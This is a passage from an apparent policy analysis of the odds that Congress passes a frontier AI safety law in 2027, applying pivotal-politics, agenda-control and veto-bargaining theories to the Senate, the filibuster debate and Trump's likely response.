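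If the president is instead a Democrat who wants AI rules, a stricter law needs only the 60th senator, while a looser one needs the 34th because it has to survive a veto. The interval moves but still covers 27 senators. Krehbiel's theory therefore gives no general reason to expect fewer laws under divided government, which fits the small differences in Mayhew's totals, but it does give a reason to expect different laws. Under an unwilling president, a strict AI law has to be acceptable to the eleventh Republican rather than only to the fourth.

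Elections matter in this theory because they move the pivots. In the outgoing Senate, Democrats have 47 votes, so the 60th vote belongs to the thirteenth of 53 Republicans and the 67th to the twentieth. Moving the 60th vote from the thirteenth Republican to the fourth is a very large shift for one election, but it overstates the gain for AI bills, because some of the departing Republicans might have been among the first to support one. Susan Collins of Maine lost, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina is retiring. Republicans also lost seats in South Carolina, Iowa and Ohio, among other seats, according to Raw Story's *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move* (2026), an opinion piece that urges Democrats to end the filibuster.

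Three states have reporting laws, so existing policy also isn't really 0. If those laws already shape what developers do nationwide, q might be closer to 15. The fourth Republican would then accept nothing above 25, and the eleventh, whose favorite is 5, would reject any increase. On this line, state action makes a stricter federal law harder to pass, because the Republicans at the pivots are less dissatisfied with existing policy. The usual argument that state laws push Congress to act relies on companies disliking several sets of rules, which the line leaves out.

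### Bills that never reach the floor

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins compare the majority party to a cartel. Its members give their leaders and committee chairs control over the schedule, and in return the leaders keep off the floor any bill that would pass despite the objections of most of the party. This power is mainly negative, because leaders can prevent a vote on a bill but can't make their members vote for it.

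Suppose strict AI rules were already in force at 70, the typical Democrat wanted 75, and the chamber's median was still 60. Republicans and a few moderate Democrats would form a simple majority in favor of loosening the rules. If we set aside the filibuster and veto, Krehbiel's theory predicts that they would succeed. Cox and McCubbins predict that the bill would never come up for a vote.

The majority party's power to keep bills off the floor matters less for a first federal law, because nearly every Democrat wants stricter rules than now exist, but it matters a great deal for preemption. A bill that overrode state laws might attract 40 Republicans and 20 Democrats, which Krehbiel would count as enough for cloture. But the other 36 Democrats would be most of the majority party, so Cox and McCubbins would expect Chuck Schumer, who will be majority leader, to block a vote on the bill.

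The midterms' biggest effect on AI bills was also on agenda control. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill in September 2026, when Republicans ran both chambers. That month John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote in the time left, and several senators said AI had not come up in depth at their weekly policy lunch, Roll Call reported. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before its six-week recess either, according to Solender. So nobody knows how many Republicans would have voted for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Schumer can schedule a vote on it from January.

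A Senate leader has less control over the agenda than a Speaker. Senators can often offer amendments on unrelated subjects, and they can filibuster almost anything the leader brings up. Cox and McCubbins built their theory mainly on the House.

### Tests of the two theories

Krehbiel tested the pivot theory on Mayhew's list of important laws. He found that Congress passed more of them when elections had narrowed the gridlock interval, and that divided government had no clear effect once he accounted for the interval. He also found that members who switched sides between repeated votes on the same bill tended to be near the pivots, as the theory predicts. But he could measure the interval only roughly, from changes in the number of seats each party held.

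In *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics* (2003), Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg used estimates of individual legislators' positions and found that individual preferences alone did not explain well how many important laws Congress passed. Versions of their model in which parties pulled their members together explained it better. Senators' private views are therefore an unreliable guide to how many Republicans would vote for an AI bill, because a senator who likes the bill may still vote with the party against it.

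The main evidence for agenda control comes from "rolls", votes in which a bill passes even though most of a party's members opposed it. Cox and McCubbins found that House majorities had rarely been rolled on final passage since the 1870s, while minorities were rolled often. Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins, in *Negative Agenda Control in the Senate and House* (2007), found that Senate majorities were about as good at avoiding rolls on the Senate's own bills. This surprised people who thought Senate leaders had little power.

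Krehbiel replied that low roll rates are weaker evidence of party control than they seem, because the majority party usually contains the median member, so most of its members will win most votes even if its leaders do nothing. Eric Lawrence, Forrest Maltzman and Steven Smith tried to avoid this problem in *Who Wins?* (2006) by comparing members at different points on the ideological scale. Majority members won at high rates even when they were far from the center, which is hard to explain without some party control over what comes to a vote.

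It is safest to assume that both theories will apply to the Senate in 2027. Most Democrats must be willing to see a bill pass, and the 60th senator must be willing to let it through. Tests of these theories rely mostly on large numbers of ordinary votes, and a few unusual senators could matter more to an AI bill than either party's average tendency.

### More than one line

Krehbiel's arithmetic depends on senators lining up on AI in roughly the same order as they do on taxes or health care, but Republicans do not. Josh Hawley of Missouri is not a moderate, yet he used a September 30 hearing to call for new AI regulation, including liability for companies whose agents hack other people's systems. His fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were mostly closer to Trump's position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida and Joni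 Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting.

That same day Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes it as the latest in a long-running dispute between the two over AI regulation. A ranking based on ordinary votes would put Cruz, Hawley and Blackburn close together on the right. It would rate Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as much more likely than any of them to vote for a Democratic bill, though she has mostly broken with her party on other subjects.

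Republicans also disagree about preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Cruz and John Thune were willing to discuss a legal duty of care for developers in a bill that would also override state laws. Hawley wants strict duties but campaigned against the 2025 ban on state regulation. A change that wins one of these senators may lose another, so the fourth Republican vote Democrats need could come from a populist, a national security hawk or an ally of the industry, depending on how the bill treats state laws.

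This makes control of the agenda more important. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when simple majority voting covers two or more issues, there is usually no stable middle position, and whoever chooses the order of proposals can greatly change the result. A sixty-vote requirement reduces that freedom considerably. Still, Schumer and Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, will have some choice over which four Republicans' votes to seek.

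### Where four Republican votes might come from

The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is almost useless for estimating how many senators would support a binding federal law. Even Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it, and the one dissenter, Tillis, is leaving the Senate. Bills that senators have sponsored or helped write are better evidence, because those senators put their names to specific duties.

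| Republican | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Sponsors a testing bill and a liability bill | Declared support for binding duties |
| Jerry Moran (Kansas) | Joined a 2024 framework for licensing the riskiest frontier models | Declared, but under a different president |
| John Thune (South Dakota) | Sponsored an AI accountability bill in 2023 and negotiated the September 2026 draft | Partial, with preemption as part of the later deal |
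| Ted Cruz (Texas) | Negotiated the September 2026 draft | Partial, with preemption as part of the deal |
| Roger Wicker (Mississippi) | Cosponsored Thune's 2023 bill | Partial, since the bill mostly covered how companies use AI |
| Ashley Moody (Florida) | Asked about incident reporting | Interest only |
| Jim Banks and Todd Young (Indiana), Eric Schmitt (Missouri) | Have worked with Democrats on other technology bills | Conjecture |
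| Bernie Moreno (Ohio), Lisa Murkowski (Alaska), John Curtis (Utah) | Have broken with the party, or might, on other subjects | Conjecture |

Hawley is the only one with current, detailed support for binding duties on frontier developers. Besides the testing bill, he has introduced legislation with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that the testing bill would "put a little more process around it". That argument is milder than the one Democrats usually make, and probably easier for another Republican to repeat.

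Moran's record is stronger than it first looks. The 2024 framework, written with Mitt Romney and two senators from the Democratic caucus, Jack Reed and Angus King, proposed federal oversight of frontier models that might help someone build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The framework was stricter than anything Thune had sponsored. But Joe Biden was president then, Romney has since left the Senate, and agreeing to a framework is much less risky for a senator than defying a president of the same party.

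Thune's 2023 bill, written with Amy Klobuchar, would have required transparency reports for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and made companies self-certify the safety of their highest-risk systems. It cleared committee and then stalled. The draft they discussed with Cruz in 2026 went further on frontier models. Negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought the draft was still the proposal most likely to lead to action that year, although senators were again arguing over how far it should go.

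The last two rows come largely from *FOUR REPUBLICAN VOTES TO GET THINGS DONE* (Crawford, 2026), a political commentator's guess at which Republicans might cross over on each issue. Crawford puts Hawley, Banks, Moreno and Schmitt in a populist group on economics and technology. Banks has worked with Elizabeth Warren on AI, but their best-known proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Schmitt has worked with Democrats on the Pentagon's AI contracts. Neither subject involves safety duties for companies that train frontier models. Moreno's joint plan with Warren was about Social Security, and Crawford suggests Murkowski mainly for health care and war powers.

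Four votes are attainable, but only one is reasonably secure. The others would probably require concessions, and the senators with the most relevant records want different ones. Hawley and Moran might support a testing bill that left state laws alone. If Thune and Cruz backed a bill, they would bring other Republicans with them, but they would want it to preempt state laws, which could lose more Democratic votes than it gained Republican ones.

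Democrats could also lose votes of their own. With 56 seats, they can reach a simple majority without John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who has often crossed party lines. Casey Burgat told Stevenson that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them". But a single holdout still matters on a cloture vote, which requires 60 votes.

Trump's attitude would affect all of these votes. If he endorsed a bill, far more than four Republicans would probably support it. If he threatened a veto, some senators who liked the bill would stop supporting it, and the rest would need 67 votes to override him rather than the 60 needed for cloture. A forecast would therefore be wrong if it multiplied the chance of cloture by the chance of a signature as though they were independent.

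### Whether four votes would become twelve

Sarah Binder suggests that a bill able to win four Republicans might win a dozen. In Krehbiel's terms, this means that the fourth and eleventh Republicans have similar policy preferences. In the invented example, moving the eleventh Republican's favorite policy from 5 to 18 would raise the strictest veto-proof law from 10 to 36, slightly below the 40 that could survive a filibuster. The Senate would then be nearly as productive with a hostile president as with a friendly one.

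Binder's guess is plausible for a subject like the budget, where most Republicans want similar things, but less convincing for AI. If the first four were Hawley, Moran and two others worried about large technology companies, the next seven might have little in common with them. A bill with strict liability and a federal floor could win the first four votes and no others.

A compromise built around Thune and Cruz fits Binder's pattern better. Republican leaders rarely support a major bill alone, and Republicans worried about both China and rogue AI systems could point to their leaders' approval. But such a bill would also divide Democrats. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that veto-proof coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, especially on bills returning power from the president to Congress. Most frontier AI bills instead give new powers to the Commerce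 Department, which Trump would control until 2029.

### Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Board

On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent. The Senate normally uses this procedure to pass minor bills that nobody opposes. It skips the usual debate and recorded vote, and a single objection stops the request. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), which cites Warner's office. Around the same time, the Senate passed two less contentious Warner bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

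Counting this as a failed cloture vote would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether Cruz had the 40 other senators he would have needed to sustain a filibuster against a united majority. No other Republican had to take a position, so the bill might have had 50 supporters or 80.

The objection shows that an AI safety bill was too controversial to pass quickly, even after a month of alarming news about AI, and that Cruz would not let this particular bill bypass the usual process. It is weaker evidence about whether he opposes all binding rules. On the same day, Everett and Gold reported that Cruz wanted to advance the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar and was "frustrated" that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election. He may have been protecting the committee's authority, or saving AI safety provisions for a package that included preemption. Blocking Blackburn's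 bill a day later fits either explanation.

Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January but will keep the right to object. A Democratic leader can respond to an objection by filing for cloture, but this takes several days that the party could use for its other promises. One determined opponent may be enough to persuade the leader not to spend those days on a minor AI bill. A major frontier bill with strong public support would be more likely to get the time.

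### Changing the sixty-vote rule

The Senate can change its practice without 60 votes. A senator claims that a simple majority is enough to end debate on a certain kind of business. The presiding officer, following precedent, rules that it isn't. The senator appeals, and a simple majority overturns the ruling, which sets a new precedent. Senators call this the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 for most nominations, and Republicans extended it to the Supreme Court in 2017.

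Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, so Democrats need 51 votes and can lose no more than five of their 56. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), at least four members of the caucus have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster outright: Fetterman, Warner, Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Angus King of Maine. Two more would be enough to save it. Warner holds this position even though one objection had just stopped the AI Safety Board bill. But abolishing the legislative filibuster wouldn't have helped that bill much, because Cruz could still have refused unanimous consent and forced the leader to use floor time.

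Other Democrats are hesitant. Andy Kim of New Jersey called a change "a double-edged sword" and wants to try other routes first, while Ed Markey of Massachusetts said the filibuster had to be part of the conversation (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). Several new senators, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, are moderates from Republican-leaning states, where a vote to end the filibuster could hurt them politically. Gregory Wawro, a Columbia political scientist who has written a history of the filibuster, warned against assuming that Democrats would all vote the same way (interview in Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*).

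Schumer's re-election as Democratic leader on December 1 made an early change to the sixty-vote rule less likely. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, called the rule anti-democratic and wanted to end it, though he left the timing to the caucus. Schumer has refused to commit either way since the midterms. He tried to weaken the filibuster in January 2022 for a voting rights bill, but two Democrats sided with the Republicans and the change failed with 48 votes. Both have since left the Senate, so Schumer's caution now probably reflects the current vote count and Trump's veto more than attachment to the rule. Even Van Hollen, in his letter to colleagues, proposed looking for four Republicans first, Mesa reports.

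There are several ways to change the rule without abolishing it:

- A talking filibuster would make opponents hold the floor and keep speaking. They could still delay an AI bill for weeks, but they would have to do it in public.
- A carve-out would let a simple majority pass bills on one subject, such as voting rights. AI would be an odd first choice, because Democrats disagree about what an AI law should contain.
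- A bipartisan package from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, would keep the sixty-vote threshold for most bills but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. It would also cut the floor time after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12.

Talking filibusters and carve-outs seem to have more support among Democrats than abolition does, according to Independent Voter News. But Merkley and Daines's package would probably help frontier AI bills more than either, depending on how many Republicans a bill would need to count as bipartisan. If Hawley alone were enough, a bill would no longer need a fourth Republican. If the package required ten, it would not help, because a bill with ten Republicans already has the votes for cloture. The package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want a vote before Daines leaves in January.

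In 2026, Trump pressed Senate Republicans to end the filibuster so that they could pass a voter ID bill, but Thune repeatedly said that the votes weren't there. Some senators put their positions in writing, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) recounts. The Republicans' refusal gives cautious Democrats an argument for keeping the rule. If Democrats ended the filibuster, a later Republican majority could also pass bills without sixty votes, and Republicans have just shown that they might not end it themselves.

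### Why abolition gains little before 2029

Removing the filibuster changes the result only in the last two rows of the table of invented positions, where the president wants stricter rules than the fourth Republican does. If Trump opposes a bill, Democrats need eleven Republican senators to override his veto, so any bill that can survive the veto already has the four Republicans it needs for cloture.

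Before 2029, abolishing the filibuster would therefore help pass only a bill that Trump would sign but that fewer than four Republican senators would let through. That could happen if Trump accepted a reporting law late in a negotiation while most Republicans held out over preemption or their own ties to the industry. But a president can usually find four senators in his own party to support a law he wants, and Democrats would have little reason to take such a controversial step for a law he merely tolerates.

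Abolishing the sixty-vote threshold could still save floor time and let Democrats pass strict bills for Trump to veto, which might help them campaign on AI in 2028. But they would give up their own protection against a future Republican majority, and Binder told Stevenson that they would get no immediate governing benefit in return. The case for abolition is stronger if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, because the fourth Republican could then be the main obstacle to a strict law.

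## The president's signature and veto

If Congress passes a frontier AI bill, Donald Trump can sign it, veto it or do nothing. If he does nothing, the bill normally becomes law after ten days, but it dies if Congress adjourns for good before then. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

A president who dislikes a bill but doesn't want to fight it can let it become law unsigned. Jonathan Lewallen, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, said that Trump's veto threats might lose their force over two years and that the administration might then quietly let some bills become law this way (Lotz, *The new battle for Congress*, 2026). An AI law enacted without Trump's signature would be just as binding on developers as one he signed.

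### How a threat changes a bill

Vetoes are puzzling because presidents usually announce their objections in advance, so Congress could meet them or work on something else. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron argues that most vetoes happen because Congress doesn't know exactly what the president would accept or whether a threat is a bluff.

The earlier line, from 0 for no duties on developers to 100 for government approval of every frontier model, can show how this works. Suppose again that existing policy is 0, Democrats want 60 and the fourth Republican senator would accept anything up to 40. Democrats don't know whether Trump's favorite policy is 5, in which case he would sign nothing above 10, or 20, in which case he would sign anything up to 40. (All these numbers are invented.) Call the chance of the second case p. A bill at 10 becomes law either way,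 while a bill at 40 becomes law with probability p and otherwise leaves policy at 0. If every point is worth the same to Democrats, they should try the stricter bill when

40p > 10, or p > 1/4.

If a veto threat lowers p below one in four, the bill shrinks from 40 to 10 without a veto. But if Trump's favorite policy is 20, he prefers a law at 10 to one at 40 because 10 is closer to 20, so he has a reason to threaten a veto even though he would sign the stricter bill. A president who would sign that bill and one who would veto it would therefore both make the threat, and Democrats can learn little from it.

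Presidents rarely veto bills, but they veto important ones more often. *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron's review of the research, reports that presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed from 1945 to 1992, but the rate was as high as 20 percent for very important bills under divided government. The parties disagree more about such bills, and Congress is more willing to spend floor time on a second attempt to pass them. A veto usually kills a minor bill, but Congress often passes a revised version of a major one.

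Congress made some concession in about 80 percent of the vetoed bills it passed again, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's summary of Cameron's 2000 book. Cameron tracked the concessions partly through roll calls. Each vote has a cut-point, the position on the left–right scale that separates the yes votes from the no votes. A shift in the cut-point toward the president suggests that the bill has moved too. The 80 percent leaves out bills that Congress abandoned after a veto, so it doesn't measure the chance that a vetoed AI bill would come back in a weaker form.

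Presidents have routinely put veto threats in writing since 1985, while actual vetoes have fallen sharply, according to *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*. Most of the president's influence on an AI bill would therefore come while committees were still drafting it. For example, Democrats who wanted mandatory testing might drop the power to block models from the bill without Trump having to veto it.

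### Bills that invite a veto

Congress sometimes passes a bill knowing that the president will veto it. Groseclose and McCarty (2001), in *The politics of blame*, explain this by the veto's effect on voters. Congress and the president know each other's views, but voters don't know how extreme the president's views are. The opposition party sends the president a popular bill so that the veto will show voters how extreme those views are. Both sides might have preferred a compromise to the existing policy, but they don't reach one because the majority gains more from the public dispute.

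Nolan McCarty's *Where do vetoes come from* (The Monkey Cage, 2015) uses the Keystone oil pipeline as an example. Barack Obama had left almost no doubt that he would use his veto, and Republicans had little hope of overriding it. But polls showed that voters favored the pipeline, and the veto divided two of Obama's allies, unions and environmentalists. Groseclose and McCarty tested their theory on presidential approval from 1956 to 1992 and found that approval fell after major vetoes under divided government, but not after minor ones.

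This changes the calculation for Democrats. If a veto were worth 5 points to them as a campaign issue, they should try the bill at 40 when

40p + 5(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/7.

The more Democrats value AI as an issue for 2028, the stricter the bill they will risk having vetoed, and the more likely they are to end up with no law. Cameron describes the typical bill of this kind as a prominent one, passed on party lines shortly before a presidential election, with no realistic chance of a veto override.

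A party-line AI bill would never reach Trump, because it would fail at cloture. In 2007 and 2008, Senate Republicans filibustered many bills that George W. Bush would presumably have vetoed. Cameron suggests they may have been protecting an unpopular president from blame for vetoing them. Republican senators could do the same for Trump, and the public would never learn whether he would have signed the bill.

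Cameron also notes that Democrats in those years had little reason to compromise, since they expected to win the White House soon. Democrats will be similarly tempted to wait in 2028. Republicans and developers have the opposite incentive, because a law negotiated with Trump would probably be milder than one written under a Democratic president.

### The record of vetoes and overrides

Presidents issued 2,597 vetoes from 1789 to the start of Trump's second term, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. Two more in December 2025 brought the total to 2,599. Only regular vetoes, which Congress can override, are relevant here.

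| | Regular vetoes | Pocket vetoes | Overridden | Share of regular vetoes overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presidents, to April 2026 | 1,533 | 1,066 | 112 | 7% |
| Gerald Ford | 48 | 18 | 12 | 25% |
| George H. W. Bush | 29 | 15 | 1 | 3% |
| Barack Obama | 12 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| Trump, first term | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Joe Biden | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Trump, second term, to April 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

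The 7 percent override rate is too low a starting point for an important bill, because it includes hundreds of vetoes of trivial bills. Grover Cleveland issued 304 regular vetoes in his first term, mostly of bills granting pensions to individual veterans who didn't qualify. From 1961 to July 2019, Congress overrode 38 of 245 regular vetoes, or 15.5 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. It overrode only one of the next 23 regular vetoes.

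Cameron reports a more encouraging rate, with Congress succeeding in about 45 percent of its override attempts between 1945 and 1992. Leaders often don't attempt an override when they expect to lose, so this rate overstates the chance that Congress would override a given veto. Edwards and colleagues found a lower rate, 10 successes in 196, partly because most of the bills that presidents opposed in their study never reached a veto.

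Trump will probably use the veto more often than he has so far. Cameron found that under divided government, presidents issue about 7.5 regular vetoes per Congress when the opposition holds 50 percent of the House, and roughly one more for each additional percentage point. Democrats will hold 260 of 435 seats, or about 60 percent, which implies 17 vetoes in 2027 and 2028. The same formula would have given 14 for Obama's last Congress and 11 or 12 for Trump's in 2019–20, but each president issued 10. About 12 may be a better guess, especially if Senate Republicans stop many bills first.

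Trump's two second-term vetoes suggest that bipartisan support may not protect an AI bill. One bill would have lowered the cost of a water pipeline for communities in Colorado, and the other would have added land to the Miccosukee tribe's reserved area in Florida. Both had Republican sponsors and had passed without a recorded vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*. Trump cited the cost to taxpayers but also complained that the tribe had obstructed his immigration policy. *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term* (Price and Kinnard, 2025) noted that the vetoes had the effect of punishing people who had opposed him on other matters. House Republicans then voted to sustain both vetoes.

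An AI bill could fail the same way if Trump were angry with its sponsor, or survive if he wanted to reward the sponsor. This is one reason to doubt any forecast based only on a bill's contents.

### What Trump has said and done about AI

Trump's most consistent request to Congress has been to override state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It committed the administration to working with Congress on a single national standard that would displace conflicting state rules while protecting children, copyright and free expression, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump also used federal money, including broadband grants, to pressure the states.

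The White House sent Congress its requests on March 20, 2026. The four-page document had 27 recommendations and would have left oversight to existing agencies, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). It asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. None of this bound anyone. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a list of recommendations with no instructions even for federal agencies. (CSET is a research center at Georgetown University.)

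The administration became more involved in the summer, as frontier models grew more capable. It issued the voluntary order on early access in June, as well as the export-control directive against two Anthropic models. In September it reached a voluntary accord with AI developers. But on September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Three weeks later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. No act of Congress penalizes a company that misses the deadline, but the White House is now asking for something close to a central duty in the FRONTIER Act.

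Trump gave mixed signals on AI regulation in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has not said how he distinguishes guardrails from robust regulation, so he could sign or reject a modest law without contradicting either statement.

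Trump's comments on vetoes in general have been more forceful but less useful, because he would have good reason to threaten vetoes whether or not he expected to bargain. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto", and afterwards he put a red hat with the word "VETO" on his desk. He told Fox News that Democrats could send him 50 bills and he would return them with "a nice stamp, veto". A spokeswoman said he was "willing to work with anyone", Lotz reported. By November 27 he was calling himself "Veto Corleone" while still signaling that he might cooperate, according to Reed (2026) in *Trump dubs himself 'Veto Corleone' as Democrats prepare to take power*.

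### Why he might sign

The most confident case for a signature is Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Writing the day after the election, he predicted that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act, one that mandated testing and approval of the most powerful models, would pass in the first few months of 2027. He reasoned that Trump hates losing and might replace the advisers who led the party to defeat, that companies would soften their opposition because they expected a Democratic president in 2029, and that AI's risks would keep getting more attention.

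Trump would find it awkward to veto mandatory evaluation as a threat to American industry if the industry's leaders had already agreed to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that AI models were outpacing safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to match a commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). But a company can accept evaluators it chooses and still oppose a law that lets the government choose them. Other donors close to the White House also want lighter rules than Anthropic does.

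The election result gives Trump a weaker reason not to veto a bill. He can't run again, so an unpopular veto would hurt JD Vance or another Republican candidate more than him. The Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that 81 percent of voters in its poll wanted candidates who supported AI safety. An advocacy group's poll about a phrase as agreeable as "AI safety" can't measure how many people would care about a veto of one particular bill.

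The administration's current practice is better evidence of whether Trump would sign a bill. Hashim and colleagues think that Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalize that practice. Most of the bills would give their new powers to Trump's Commerce Department, so he would give up less power than presidents usually do when Congress regulates an industry. He would also gain clearer legal authority over companies that now cooperate voluntarily.

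### Why he might refuse

If the administration can already review models and get developers to hire auditors, Trump may see little need for a statute. Voluntary arrangements let him change the terms whenever he likes, make exceptions for favored companies and take credit for the result. A statute would bring lawsuits and deadlines, and Democratic committee chairs would question officials who missed those deadlines. It would also leave the new powers to his successor.

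The December 31 auditor deadline will test this argument. If every leading developer complies, Trump can say the voluntary approach works. If one refuses, or hires a friendly auditor who checks very little, the case for penalties becomes much stronger. An accident could also change his mind, but a few outages probably won't. After failures disrupted email, air travel and banking in November, Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack, and Vance told Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down."

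However, Trump can't broadly override state laws through executive action. He has been asking Congress for an override since December 2025, and two more state laws take effect on January 1. This is the main weakness in the argument that he has no use for a statute. He might still reject the current bills, because SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would each add federal duties without the override, which is his most frequent request.

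The two readings are therefore partly compatible, since Trump could want executive control over testing and still sign a testing bill in return for preemption. They differ on whether he would sign one without preemption, and the evidence that he would is thin. It consists mostly of the remark about guardrails and the expectation that pressure will grow.

Even a bill with preemption might not win the president's signature. The White House was skeptical of the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June, even though it offered three years of preemption in return for fairly light duties. The White House might be more receptive now, after the September accord and the task force, but the draft would lose many Democrats. Some of Trump's Republican allies also want stricter terms than the White House requested. Senator Marsha Blackburn's "Trump America AI Act", a draft from March, mostly followed the administration's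 priorities but differed on developers' liability, according to Alston Privacy.

### Terms for each strength of law

Trump has not clearly endorsed or rejected any current frontier AI bill by name. The table compares what he or his administration has accepted in practice with the objections each type of law would face.

| Strength | Closest thing accepted so far | Refused or demanded |
|---|---|---|
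| Reporting law | A national standard in principle, and "guardrails" that don't put the country far behind China | Wants state laws overridden, and the White House doubted the June draft even with an override |
| Testing law | Voluntary tests before release, and a deadline for hiring outside auditors | Has not accepted a legal duty with penalties, and asked Congress in March to rely on existing agencies |
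| Approval law | Emergency use of export controls against two models | Opposes "any form of robust regulation", and made the June order voluntary after an adviser had suggested proof of safety before release |

A reporting law with preemption is the easiest of these for Trump to sign. He could plausibly sign a testing law with preemption, since it would mainly turn existing requests into requirements, but he might insist that companies choose their own evaluators. A testing law with a federal floor would need a change in his position or an unusually strong push from Republicans.

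An approval law would most directly contradict the president's November 19 remark. But his administration has been quicker to restrict a model than to write general rules for all developers, so he might be more willing to sign a law creating an emergency power than one imposing a long list of routine duties. An emergency power would let him act against a particular company and otherwise require little of him. Democrats might then negotiate over how to limit that power.

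### What an override would take

If Trump vetoed the bill, a united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 House Republicans to override the veto. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and the other chamber votes only if the override passes there. Democratic leaders could send Trump a House bill, since an override would be easier in the House. A win there might then put pressure on undecided senators.

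Under President George H. W. Bush, Democrats had 260 House seats and 55 senators in 1989, almost exactly what they will have in January, and slightly more in 1991. Congress overrode one of his 29 regular vetoes, to enact a 1992 law regulating cable television. The override came a month before the presidential election, when voters were angry about their cable bills. An override on behalf of consumers against an industry is therefore possible with majorities of this size, but this one took a rare combination of circumstances in a Congress where members crossed party lines more easily.

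A bill's vote on first passage is also a less reliable guide to an override than it seems. Krehbiel found that members near the veto pivot are the most likely to switch sides between votes, and these are the Republicans a president would lobby first. The House Republicans who sustained Trump's vetoes in January 2026 had let the same bills pass without requesting a recorded vote.

Congress has overridden Trump only once in his two terms, on the annual defense bill in January 2021. The number of Republicans who might defy him on AI is still small, and only five in the House have backed the main bills. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana have both sponsored binding duties. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September, would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. But supporting a shutdown button is much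 easier than voting to override Trump's veto of a testing or approval law, and even with both men, Democrats would need at least nine more Republican senators to override him.

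## Must-pass bills, budget bills and the calendar

A frontier AI law could reach Trump as part of a larger bill. Congressional leaders often attach smaller measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defense authorization and the bills that fund the government. Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act as part of a larger bill in 2022, and did the same with the TikTok law in 2024.

Attaching an AI bill to the defense bill mainly saves floor time. Opponents can filibuster a free-standing bill twice, while a section of the defense bill uses time that the Senate would spend anyway. A senator or president who would reject a separate AI bill may also hesitate to block a defense bill that includes a pay raise for soldiers. But the AI section's sponsors want the defense bill to pass too, so a president who objects to the section can often get it removed by threatening to hold up the whole bill.

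### How the defense bill picks up other measures

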